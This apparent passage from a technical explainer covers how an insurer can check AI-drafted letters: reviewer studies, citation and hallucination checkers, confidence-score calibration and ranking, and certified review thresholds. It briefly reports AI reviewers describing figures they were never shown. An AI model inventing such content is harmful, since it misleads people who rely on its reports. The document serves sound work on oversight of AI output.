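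One group saw only search results and quotations from web pages. When the AI fact-checker's verdict, which they couldn't see, was right, these workers were correct 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for workers with no help. When it was wrong, the evidence made no significant difference (64.0% compared with 61.5%). Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were correct 86% of the time when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided workers when it was wrong. Over all 280 sentences, only the group that saw evidence without a verdict did significantly better than the unaided group.

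The benefit disappeared with practice. By a later round, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% among workers from the same pool. Showing them evidence no longer raised their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing them the full output with verdicts and confidence lowered it. An insurer that tested such a tool on new staff could misjudge how it would affect experienced staff.

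Evidence is also slow to use. In a follow-up round with evidence, workers took about four minutes per sentence, but the insurer's reviewers have only five minutes for an entire letter. Opening a plan at the right clause should be much quicker than sifting through web pages, but reviewers still couldn't do it for every sentence.

Giving reviewers several possible answers to choose from doesn't reliably help them when the AI is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. They did 17.4 percentage points better than unaided participants on questions where the AI was right. On questions where it was wrong, they did 5.3 points better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

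### Explanations

An AI's explanation might help a reviewer spot a wrong answer by exposing the faulty step behind it, but it might also make that answer more persuasive. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. Some had no AI help, and the others received GPT-4's advice in one of three formats.

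| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% for the top one | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

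The last column gives only weak support for Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify GPT-4's errors. Radiologists resisted wrong diagnoses about as often with no real explanation as with step-by-step reasoning. They did much worse with the list of five, perhaps because a list makes people less likely to think of a diagnosis that isn't on it. Each percentage is based on the four to seven cases that GPT-4 got wrong in that format, and those weren't always the same cases.

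The reasoning itself seems to have had little influence. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists in the step-by-step group followed it 91% of the time if the explanation was correct and 94% if it contained errors. Radiologists who were checking each step should have followed the diagnosis less often when the explanation contained errors.

Part of the 12.2-point gain must come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. In cases where its correctness was the same in every format, the step-by-step format had no significant effect. But across all cases, the format still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for correctness, so it's unclear whether the format itself helps. The step-by-step advice also averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the plain answer, so an insurer would have to give its reviewers more time to read it.

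### Citation lookup and other automated checkers

Software can do some checks for reviewers. Free Law Project, an American non-profit, runs a free tool that opens the court decision a citation points to. Hicks explains that the web page looks up one citation at a time, while a version for developers checks a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. A lookup takes seconds and should expose most invented cases, but it can wrongly flag a real decision that is missing from the database.

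But a lookup can't establish that a real case supports the claim, so it catches none of the real cases that are misdescribed. To catch those, Hicks recommends reading the decision carefully. For arguments that are legally sound but hurt the client, Hicks recommends review by a lawyer who knows the client.

Misdescribed sources may be far more common than missing ones. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) examined research reports that 14 AI models wrote with links to web pages. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. A reviewer who checked only whether links opened would pass nearly all of these citations.

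Those support figures may be too low. An AI model judged the citations, after the researchers had compared 50 to 100 of its verdicts with their own. The software also assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covered every uncited sentence before it, so a sentence could be marked unsupported because it was checked against a source that wasn't meant for it. Even with the best model, a person would still have to look into nearly a quarter of the citations.

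Some checkers go further and compare the claim itself with the source, but they also make mistakes. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 606 flags that such a checker raised on answers about heart disease. Only 284 were real hallucinations, while 235 were the checker's errors and 87 came from differences between sources or guideline versions. Most of the real hallucinations were small errors, such as a slightly wrong numerical cut-off, that a tired reader could easily miss. The checker catches such errors, but somebody has to examine about two flags for every real one.

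### AI systems as reviewers

An AI reviewer reads the whole document and reports the errors it finds. For *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) inserted 1,164 contradictions into copies of 257 AI research papers, one per copy. Their own system wrote four reviews of each copy, and at least one review identified the contradiction in over 70% of the copies where it affected a main claim. The system found fewer of the contradictions in minor details.

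They then tried the system on papers that authors had withdrawn because of real mistakes. It identified the mistake named in the withdrawal notice for 16% of the papers, or 26% if a similar criticism counted. The other three AI review systems in the comparison did worse.

The drop from 70% to 16% exaggerates the difference between inserted and real errors. Most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and theoretical physics, where mistakes may be harder to find, and some of the withdrawal notices were too vague to match. But inserted errors still seem easier to find. People who read a sample of 50 judged that 34% didn't fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences. An insurer that tests its checker with clumsy planted errors will overestimate how many real errors the checker catches.

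An AI reviewer's instructions also affect how many errors it finds. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 conference papers and had two older open-weight models review them. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check numbers, figures and claims. Alharbi counted only the planted errors, so the extra detections may have come with extra false alarms. Newer systems can do far better. Those in Litvak's test together caught 93 of 100 errors.

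Half of the reviews that Alharbi's models wrote without access to a paper's figures described the figures anyway. An AI reviewer can therefore introduce fabrications, and a person who reads its report instead of the paper has no way to notice them.

### Machine-checked proof

Mathematicians have a much stronger substitute for reading. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, an author writes both the theorem and its proof as code. A small program then checks that every step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier steps. If the argument has a gap, the check fails, however convincing the paper is in English.

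When a proof checker accepts a proof, nobody has to read the proof to know that the formal statement is true. The checker detects practically 100% of invalid steps, and this rate doesn't fall through fatigue or after a long run of correct proofs. A 10,000-line proof takes a reviewer no longer than a 100-line proof.

A person must still check that the formal statement matches the intended claim. In Lean's natural numbers, which have no negatives, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a formula copied from a paper can change meaning. A definition can also be so strict that nothing satisfies it, which makes any theorem about all the objects that satisfy it true but worthless. Lean would accept a valid proof in either case. The reviewer has to read the statement and every definition it relies on, and check that the author hasn't added an assumption.

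Most of what an insurer writes can't be expressed as a rule that software can check, but a few things can. Suppose members have 180 days to appeal. Software can confirm that the deadline in each of the 10,000 letters is exactly 180 days after the letter's date, and it will catch every arithmetic error. But if the plan counts from the date of the decision, a few days earlier, every letter will pass the check and give a deadline that is too late. To prevent that, someone has to compare the rule with the plan's wording, but only once for each version of the plan.

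## Confidence scores: what they must do before they can direct review

For the statements that software can't check against a rule, the insurer needs an estimate of which drafts are most likely to be wrong. Many systems provide this estimate as a confidence score, a number meant to show how likely an output is to be correct.

A useful score needs both calibration and ranking power, and a score can have one without the other. Calibration means that scores match observed frequencies, so letters scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten. Ranking power is how well the score places faulty letters below sound ones.

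Suppose a system scores every letter 0.98. Because 2% of the insurer's drafts are faulty, this score is perfectly calibrated, but the insurer can't use it to decide which letters to read first. Another system scores every sound letter 0.2 and every faulty one 0.1. These scores are very badly calibrated, but if the insurer started with the lowest scores, it would read all 200 faulty letters before any sound ones.

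### Measuring calibration and ranking power

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Analysts sort outputs into bins by score, compare each bin's average score with the share of its outputs that are correct, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |a_b − s_b|

Here N is the number of outputs, n_b is the number in bin b, a_b is the share of those that are correct, and s_b is their average score.

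The usual measure of ranking power is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen sound output scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one, counting ties as half:

AUROC = (W + T/2) / (R × F)

R is the number of sound outputs and F is the number of faulty ones. Of the pairs with one of each, W is the number in which the sound output scores higher, and T is the number of ties. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

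Ten invented letters, two of them faulty, are enough to work through both formulas.

| | Constant score | Badly scaled score | Two-level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters 1–5 (sound) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Letters 6–8 (sound) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Letters 9–10 (faulty) | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 0.81 |

For the two-level score, all five letters scored 0.9 are sound, a gap of 0.1 between the score and the proportion sound. Of the five scored 0.5, three are sound, a proportion of 0.6 and also a gap of 0.1, so the ECE is 0.10. Pairing each of the eight sound letters with each of the two unsound ones gives 16 pairs. The sound letter scores higher in ten pairs and ties in six. Counting each tie as half gives (10 + 3) / 16 = 0.81.

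Bad scaling is easy to repair. In Platt scaling, analysts use a sample of checked outputs to fit a rising curve that converts each score into a probability. Because the curve only rises, the outputs stay in the same order. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) used this method in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* to cut the ECE of their best score from 0.22 to 0.006, while its AUROC stayed at 0.88. No such curve can improve the constant score's ranking, because letters with the same score will still have the same score afterwards.

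To find its 2,000 riskiest letters, the insurer only needs scores that rank letters well by risk. Under the bell-curve model used earlier for reviewers' suspicion, those 2,000 would include about 73 of the 200 faulty letters at an AUROC of 0.64, 125 at 0.80 and 156 at 0.88. A random 2,000 would include about 40. To decide whether a particular letter is worth a $5 check, the insurer also needs a reliable estimate of the probability that it is faulty.

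When errors are rare, even a small ECE can matter. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, trained a model to answer questions about the results of randomised trials. On 1,218 test questions, its ECE was 0.017. Its scores also ranked answers well, since 7.3% of all answers were wrong but only 2.6% of the most confident 80%. However, the 966 answers in the top bin had an average score of 98.4%, and 97.4% of them were right, so there were 25 errors compared with about 15 expected from the scores. The difference may partly be chance, but an insurer with an error rate of 2% can't treat an ECE of 0.017 as negligible.

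### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token before it picks one. Software turns the chosen tokens' probabilities into a score by averaging their logarithms and converting the average back into a probability. If the three tokens of a dollar amount had probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the score would be about 0.62.

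Using the model's own probabilities as a confidence score takes almost no extra computation, since the model computes them anyway, but some suppliers don't release them. The score also reflects how predictable the wording was, so a true sentence can score badly because there were several other good ways to phrase it, and a popular misconception can score well.

Alves and Vermeersch tested such scores on 10,705 questions, nearly all about a passage that contained the answer. The AUROC was 0.80 when they averaged over only the answer's tokens. It fell to 0.64 when they averaged over everything the model wrote, including formatting and a longer explanation.

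Anyone with access to a model's internals can train a small classifier on its hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing text. A classifier of this kind produced the AUROC of 0.88. Training it took under two minutes but required about 88,000 answers already marked right or wrong. Software could mark those by comparing them with reference answers, but an insurer would have to pay people to check letters.

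### Stated confidence

A cheaper approach is to ask the model how sure it is, in the same request or a separate one. This works with any model and adds little cost. Alves and Vermeersch tried both versions.

| Source of the score | ECE before rescaling | AUROC | Automatic share with 95% of released answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on hidden states | 0.22 | 0.88 | 62.1% |
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.11 | 0.80 | 15.4% |
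| Model judging its answer in a separate request | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.5% |
| Confidence stated along with the answer | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0% |

The best-calibrated scores were the worst at ranking answers. The confidence the model stated with each answer took only eight values across all 10,705 answers, most of them close to the model's overall accuracy. An insurer that chose its score by expected calibration error alone would have picked one of the two with which it could release almost nothing.

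That test used Gemma 2, a Google model with only two billion parameters, so its poor self-assessment is weak evidence about larger models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Newer releases have since overtaken those models. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 0.103. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, which was worse than Google's previous generation.

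A confidence score's usefulness depends on when the model is asked for it. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its confidence on mathematics problems before and after solving them. The AUROC, which measures how well those scores separated right answers from wrong ones, was 0.500 before, no better than guessing, and 0.791 after. A system that uses confidence given before the attempt to decide which cases are easy enough to automate could be sorting them at random.

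How a model is asked for its confidence matters too, at least in small, older models. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models to express confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as a verbal label, or by choosing whether to answer or pass. The three measures barely correlated, with coefficients between −0.07 and 0.25. Most of the numbers were 90 or higher, but when a wrong answer carried a penalty, the models passed on more than a quarter of the questions they had scored that high.

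### Agreement among repeated answers

Language models usually pick tokens with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. If ten attempts give the same deductible, the figure is more likely to be right than if they give four different ones. The share of attempts that agree can serve as a confidence score.

Sentences need an extra step, because two answers can mean the same in different words. Semantic entropy, a method from 2023, handles this by grouping answers by meaning. Software puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and then measures how spread out the groups are. In its simplest form, where p is the share of answers in each group,

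Semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If seven mean the operation is covered and three mean it isn't, the entropy is 0.61. If the answers split evenly among five meanings, with two answers each, the entropy is 1.61.

Ten attempts cost about ten times as much as one, and comparing every pair of answers requires 45 comparisons. The method needs adapting for a whole letter, since two letters rarely mean exactly the same thing. The insurer could instead compare the deductible, the deadline and the reason for refusal given in each draft.

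Generating several answers to each question takes more computation, but it can improve ranking. On 842 questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had every score, agreement among ten answers had twice the resolution of stated confidence. Resolution measures how far a score separates groups of outputs with different accuracy. The agreement score's ECE was also about twice as high, but rescaling could probably fix that.

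### A second model that checks the sources

The insurer can also give a second model the letter and the member's file and ask whether the file supports the statements in the letter. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's gpt-6-sol with five "decision models", which return a probability for each of a few fixed verdicts instead of writing text. In one test of 2,675 AI answers and summaries with their source material, gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% of the hallucinated outputs and wrongly flagged 28.8% of the others. A decision model called pplx missed 31.5% and wrongly flagged 3.2%.

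Both were right about 83% of the time, averaged over faulty and sound outputs. If the insurer's letters resemble the test material, the two would behave very differently there.

| Checker | Faulty letters flagged, of 200 | Sound letters flagged, of 9,800 | Cost of running the checker | Cost of reading flagged letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 188 | 2,822 | $41 | $15,050 |
| pplx | 137 | 314 | $0.34 | $2,255 |

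The software costs little compared with the reviewers' time. Using Gpt-6-sol would catch 51 more faulty letters for about $12,800 extra, or $250 each. That is worth paying to catch wrong appeal deadlines but not misprinted opening hours.

A checker's own confidence is a weak guide to when it is wrong. Across the five kinds of error that Liu and colleagues tested, gpt-6-sol gave a confidence of 0.9 or more to 88% of all its verdicts and to 69% of its wrong ones.

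A checker also can't catch an error in its source. If the member database lists a deductible of $1,500 and the plan document lists $2,500, a letter drafted from the database and checked against it will be wrong and get a high score. Repeated drafts will agree, since they all use the same record. If the drafting model gave the right figure, the checker would flag it as unsupported. To find such errors, the insurer has to compare the database with the plan document or another independent record.

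### Inventions that the model repeats

Agreement between a model's answers fails as a confidence score when the model makes the same mistake every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sampled 15 extra answers to each question from four models that are now old. Semantic entropy separated correct answers well from errors that varied between samples, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92. For errors that all 15 samples repeated, the AUROCs were 0.36 to 0.54.

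This result is partly true by definition, because Tan and colleagues selected errors with perfect agreement, and no measure of agreement can rank those below correct answers. How common such errors are matters more. Across models of increasing size, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while repeated ones stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined answers that models gave with high confidence and found that over 68% of the errors persisted through ten new samples. Agreement among samples ranked those answers hardly better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.535 and 0.516 for two models.

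Letting a model reason before it answers can make agreement among its answers more misleading. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models on five sets of questions with reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. On one set of hard science questions, the smaller model's chance of such a match rose from 65% to 77%. Reasoning also made errors rarer, so it can still be the better choice for drafting.

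A model that is allowed to say "I don't know" invents less, but the inventions that remain are hard to find. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) looked for errors that two models made confidently under every rephrasing of a question. Such errors made up 36% of all wrong responses when the models had to answer and 4% when the instructions allowed them to express uncertainty. On average, seven detectors based on uncertainty missed about a third of these errors in the first case and half in the second, though the detectors varied a lot. An insurer should still let its model leave a field blank, because a blank is much easier to notice than an invention.

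A model from another developer may not share the mistake. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong. But models can share misunderstandings. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) tested four coding agents on 50 tasks. GPT-5 was consistently wrong on 19 of them and Llama 4 on 33. On seven tasks, at least three of the four agents were consistently wrong.

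The insurer's own instructions could lead the model to invent the same detail repeatedly. If the template has a line for "our recent phone call", every draft may mention a call, and a second model reading only the draft might find that plausible. A search of the call records would show that there was no call, however many drafts mention one.

### Groups that the average hides

Confidence scores can be well calibrated over all letters but far off for one kind of letter. Suppose every letter scores 0.98, which implies an error rate of 2%. If 90 of 9,000 routine letters and 110 of 1,000 letters about appeals are faulty, the overall error rate is 2%, so the ECE is zero. But the error rate is 1% for the routine letters and 11% for the appeal letters, more than five times what their score implies.

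Liu and colleagues found that the dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in the decision models' overconfidence, and the choice of model for 15%. When one model, gpt-6-luna, checked outputs against sources, it was right less than half the time at every confidence level between 0.55 and 0.95. A single expected calibration error (ECE) pooled over all the datasets would have hidden this failure.

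The insurer should therefore measure calibration separately for each type of letter and each language. Each may need its own threshold. The insurer will also need enough checked letters of each type. A random sample of 200 would include only about 20 letters about appeals, two of them faulty, which is too few to tell an error rate of 11% from one of 5%.

### After the model or the letters change

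A score can lose its calibration even if the software doesn't change. Suppose a new range of plans raises the insurer's error rate from 2% to 6%, while sound and faulty letters each keep their usual spread of scores. The scores still rank letters as well as before, but the odds of error at every score are about 3.1 times as high, so a letter whose score implied a 10% risk now has a risk of about 26%.

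Usually the ranking gets worse too. Alves and Vermeersch applied their classifier, trained on hidden states, to six other collections of questions without retraining it. At the same threshold, the share of released answers that were wrong rose from 5% to 12%. Choosing a new threshold brought accuracy back to 95% but cut the share of answers released automatically from 62.1% to 20.7%. Some of this drop came from harder questions, since the model answered 65% of them correctly, compared with 81% before. The AUROC also fell, from 0.88 to 0.83. With any of the other scores, no more than 0.4% of the new answers could be released at 95% accuracy.

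Changing a model's settings can reverse what its confidence score predicts. In one of the models Althoubi tested, a high token probability for the answer predicted a right answer when reasoning was off but a wrong one when it was on. If an insurer using that model turned on reasoning to improve its letters and kept sending the lowest-scored ones to reviewers, the reviewers would get the letters most likely to be right.

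The score therefore needs a new test on freshly checked letters after any change of model, prompt or settings. The test has to include letters with high scores, because those go out unread and nobody would catch their errors if the score had stopped working.

### Scoring claims instead of letters

One false sentence barely affects the average score of a long text. *Lost in Stories* (2026) measured entropy, which is higher when a model is less certain of the next token, in long AI-written stories. For one model, entropy averaged 1.14 over whole stories and 1.28 in passages with consistency errors. If one sentence in a 20-sentence letter averaged 1.28 and the rest averaged 1.14, the letter's average would rise by about 0.007, or 0.6%, which is much smaller than the ordinary differences between letters.

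Confidence scores tend to be less reliable for longer answers. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. The AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.81 for short trivia answers to 0.68 for biographies containing many facts, and the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.84 to 0.72. The biographies may also have been harder to judge for reasons other than length.

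The insurer can instead score each field, such as the deductible or the appeal deadline, and each claim in the text. A reviewer with five minutes then knows which clause to check first. The insurer can also combine each claim's probability of error with the harm an error would do, so that the reviewer checks a doubtful deadline before a doubtful greeting. An empty field reveals an omission, which sentence scores can't.

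Someone still has to decide whether to send the whole letter to a reviewer, which requires a risk for the document. If a letter makes k claims with error probabilities p₁ to p_k, and the errors are independent, then

Chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_k)

A letter with 20 claims, each with a 1% chance of being false, has an 18% chance of containing at least one error if the errors are independent. Without assuming independence, we can only conclude from the claim scores that the chance is between 1% (if all the errors happen together) and 20% (if no two ever do).

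Errors often happen together because claims share a source. If all 20 claims came from one member record, and the only possible error was the model opening another member's record, the risk of a faulty letter would be close to 1%, but a faulty letter would be wrong throughout. If the claims came from four records, five from each, the risk would be 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. The insurer can group claims by source, then check a sample of whole letters to see whether the calculated risks match the share that are faulty.

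Some calculations don't require the errors to be independent. The expected number of false claims is the sum of the claims' probabilities of being false, even if the errors cluster. In this letter, it is 0.2. The expected loss is the sum of each claim's probability of being false times the loss if it is false, provided that the losses add up.

Errors can also lead to further errors, because a model continues from what it has already written. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that an unsupported claim made the next claim 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported, with the strongest effect in the largest model compared. When errors are this rare, the effect hardly changes a letter's risk of containing one. If each claim's overall chance of error stayed at 1%, even a ratio of 1.71 would lower that risk only from 18.2% to 18.1%.

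Semantic entropy was about 30% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first one in a run, so the later claims looked safer than the one that started the run. A reviewer who finds an invented phone call should therefore check the next few sentences against the file too, even if their confidence scores are high.

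## Setting the threshold for sending an output to a person

Once a score gives a believable risk for each letter, the insurer has to decide how much risk justifies a check. Write p for the estimated probability that one particular letter is faulty, L for the loss if it goes out faulty, d for the detection rate and c for the cost of a check. (Here c is a sum of money, not review coverage.) A check prevents the loss only if the letter is faulty and the reviewer notices, so on average it saves p × d × L. It pays for itself when

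p × d × L > c

which makes the review threshold

p* = c / (d × L)

Suppose the insurer's score sorts its 10,000 letters into 5,000 with a 0.2% risk of being faulty, 3,000 with a 1% risk and 2,000 with an 8% risk. These groups contain 10, 30 and 160 faulty letters, for the usual total of 200. If each check costs $5 and reviewers catch 70% of the faulty letters they check, the threshold depends on the loss as follows.

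| Loss from a faulty letter | Review threshold | Letters worth checking |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 7.1%, or 1 in 14 | The 2,000 riskiest |
| $2,000 | 0.36%, or 1 in 280 | The 5,000 riskiest |
| $50,000 | 0.014%, or 1 in 7,000 | All 10,000 |

If the loss is below $7.14, a check isn't worth $5 even when the letter is certain to be wrong.

The threshold rises when reviewers catch fewer faults. If reviewers caught only a third of faults, as the physicians in Biro's experiment did, the threshold for a $2,000 loss would rise from 0.36% to 0.75%. The insurer should then buy fewer checks, even though more harm gets through, because each check prevents less harm.

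Checking a sound letter can also do some harm. With probability f, the false alarm rate, the reviewer wrongly marks it, and somebody has to recheck it while the member waits. If each false alarm costs F, the average cost of a check is c + (1 − p) × f × F, and the threshold becomes

p* = (c + f × F) / (d × L + f × F)

With a false alarm rate of 5% and an assumed cost of $20 per false alarm, the threshold rises to only 0.43% for a $2,000 loss but to 8.5% for a $100 loss. Because 8.5% is above the risk of even the riskiest group, none of the letters with a $100 loss is worth checking any more.

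### Losses too large for any score

For a letter that could cost $50,000, the threshold is 0.014%, or about 1 in 7,000, which is so low that the insurer can't use a score to tell which letters are safe to release. Among the most confident answers in Li's test of questions about clinical trials, 2.6% were wrong, about 180 times the threshold. To show with 95% confidence that a group of letters has an error rate below the threshold, the insurer would have to check about 21,000 of them and find no errors.

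The remaining options are to review every such letter or not use AI to draft them. Reviewing every letter is much better than reviewing none. But if a missed fault in any of the 10,000 letters caused this loss, reviewers would still miss 60 faulty letters a month, for an expected monthly loss of $3 million.

### Chow's rule and learning to defer

Engineers had a similar problem with pattern recognition long before language models. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow described the best rule for a system that can leave an item unclassified. The system should reject an item when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the cost of rejecting it. (*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces a version of the rule to a paper Chow published in 1957.)

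For the insurer, Chow's threshold would be c / L. The formula leaves out the detection rate because, under Chow's rule, a rejection costs the same whatever the person does next. For a $2,000 loss, the threshold would be 0.25% instead of 0.36%.

An organisation that can't put a dollar value on a faulty output can instead limit the error rate among the outputs it releases, or fix the share it releases and minimise the error rate. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that both problems have the same kind of solution as Chow's. The system ranks outputs by expected loss and releases everything below a cut-off, choosing at random among those exactly at the cut-off if necessary.

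Reviewers catch some errors more often than others. Suppose one letter has a 10% chance of mentioning a phone call that never happened, an error reviewers catch 10% of the time. Another has a 4% chance of stating the wrong deductible, which they catch 90% of the time. If either error would cost $200, checking the first letter saves $2 on average and checking the second saves $7.20. If a check costs $5, only the second letter is worth checking, although the first is more likely to be wrong.

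Learning-to-defer methods take such differences into account. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with first framing the problem. Mozannar and Sontag, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), define the whole system's loss as the model's loss on the items it keeps plus the expert's loss on the items it hands over. They train one function to answer and another to decide who should answer. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) extends the approach to several people with limited time, so a system could send appeal letters to the reviewer who handles them best.

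These methods need records of how people did on many individual cases. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* points out that most earlier work assumes these records already exist or are affordable to collect. An insurer without them could still estimate a separate detection rate for each kind of fault and use these rates in the cost rule.

### Risk–coverage curves

An organisation that prefers to limit its error rate needs to know how that rate changes as it releases more outputs without review. Researchers plot this as a risk–coverage curve, where "coverage" is the share of outputs released this way. The insurer's three groups give three points on the curve.

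| Letters released unread | Automatic share | Faulty letters among them | Error rate among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 5,000 safest | 50% | 10 | 0.2% |
| The 8,000 safest | 80% | 40 | 0.5% |
| All | 100% | 200 | 2% |

If the score couldn't rank outputs by their risk of error, the error rate would be 2% whatever share of outputs was accepted automatically. A score can also rank outputs fairly well without identifying any that are safe to accept unchecked. In *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026), a study of models that turn questions into database queries, even the answers with the most agreement across repeated attempts were wrong too often, so no agreement threshold could isolate a low-risk group.

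A limit on the average error rate can let through some very risky letters. Suppose the insurer sets the limit at 1%. It can release the 8,000 safest letters, whose error rate is 0.5%, and then another 571 from the riskiest group before the average reaches 1%. Each of those 571 has an 8% chance of being faulty. If a faulty letter costs $2,000, checking one of the 571 costs $5 and saves $112 on average. The insurer should also apply the cost rule to each letter wherever it can estimate the loss.

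### Certifying a threshold with checked letters

In practice the insurer has to estimate the curve from a sample of checked letters, and a threshold can look safe on a sample by luck. A common remedy is to require that even a pessimistic estimate of the error rate stays below the limit:

1. Draw a random sample of letters, check all of them, and record each letter's score and whether it is faulty.
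2. For each candidate threshold, count the sampled letters that the insurer would have released, n, and the faulty ones among them, k.
3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate. For 95% confidence, this is the highest true error rate that would still produce k or fewer faults in n letters 5% of the time.
4. Among the thresholds whose bound is below the limit, choose the one that releases the most letters. If there are none, release nothing unread.

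This is the Clopper–Pearson bound. If δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong (0.05 for 95% confidence) and a sample of n outputs contains no faults, the bound equals 1 − δ^(1/n). Testing several thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by chance, so for K candidates the calculation uses δ / K in place of δ.

Suppose the insurer sets a limit of 1%, wants 95% confidence, considers the three automatic shares in the table, and finds faults in exactly the expected proportions. With a sample of 2,000 letters, it can certify only the safest half, where 2 faults in 1,000 letters give a bound of 0.77%. The 80% share fails because 8 faults in 1,600 letters give a bound of 1.03%, although the observed rate is only 0.5%. With a sample of 4,000 letters, the bound for the 80% share falls to 0.84% and it passes. The extra 2,000 checks cost $10,000, but the insurer then avoids reading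 3,000 letters a month, which saves $15,000 a month.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) describes this procedure for AI answers to questions, including the possibility that it returns no threshold. The paper also gives a simpler formula, the Hoeffding bound, but it is far too loose for rare errors. For 8 faults in 1,600 letters, a rate of 0.5%, it gives an upper bound of 4.1%. The printed algorithm leaves out the division by K, so the proof is the better guide for implementing the method.

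The guarantee depends on future letters coming from the same mix as the sample, so a new range of plans can void it. It also covers only the faults the checkers found. If the checkers found 70% of the faults, a certified error rate of 1% could mean a true rate of about 1.4%.

The strength of the guarantee also varies between methods. The one in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) mainly keeps the error rate below the limit on average across all possible samples, so an insurer that draws an unlucky sample could still exceed its limit.

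### What a sample of 200 can certify

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, applied the Clopper–Pearson procedure to 11 open models, using the confidence they stated with their answers. The models answered multiple-choice questions from two sets, one on school science and one built around popular misconceptions. For each set, Shen chose thresholds on 200 questions and tested them on the rest.

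With a limit of 20% errors and 95% confidence, only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set received a certified threshold.

| Model and questions | Automatic share | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, science | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, misconceptions | 43.6% | 14.2% |

No model got a certificate with an error limit of 10%. Qwen2.5-14B would have met this limit with no threshold, since it got only 8.2% of all the science test questions wrong, but 200 questions were too few to establish this. Luck may also matter when the sample is this small. Gemma3-12B answered more of the science questions correctly than Qwen2.5-7B (89.2% against 87.9%) but still got no certificate at 20%.

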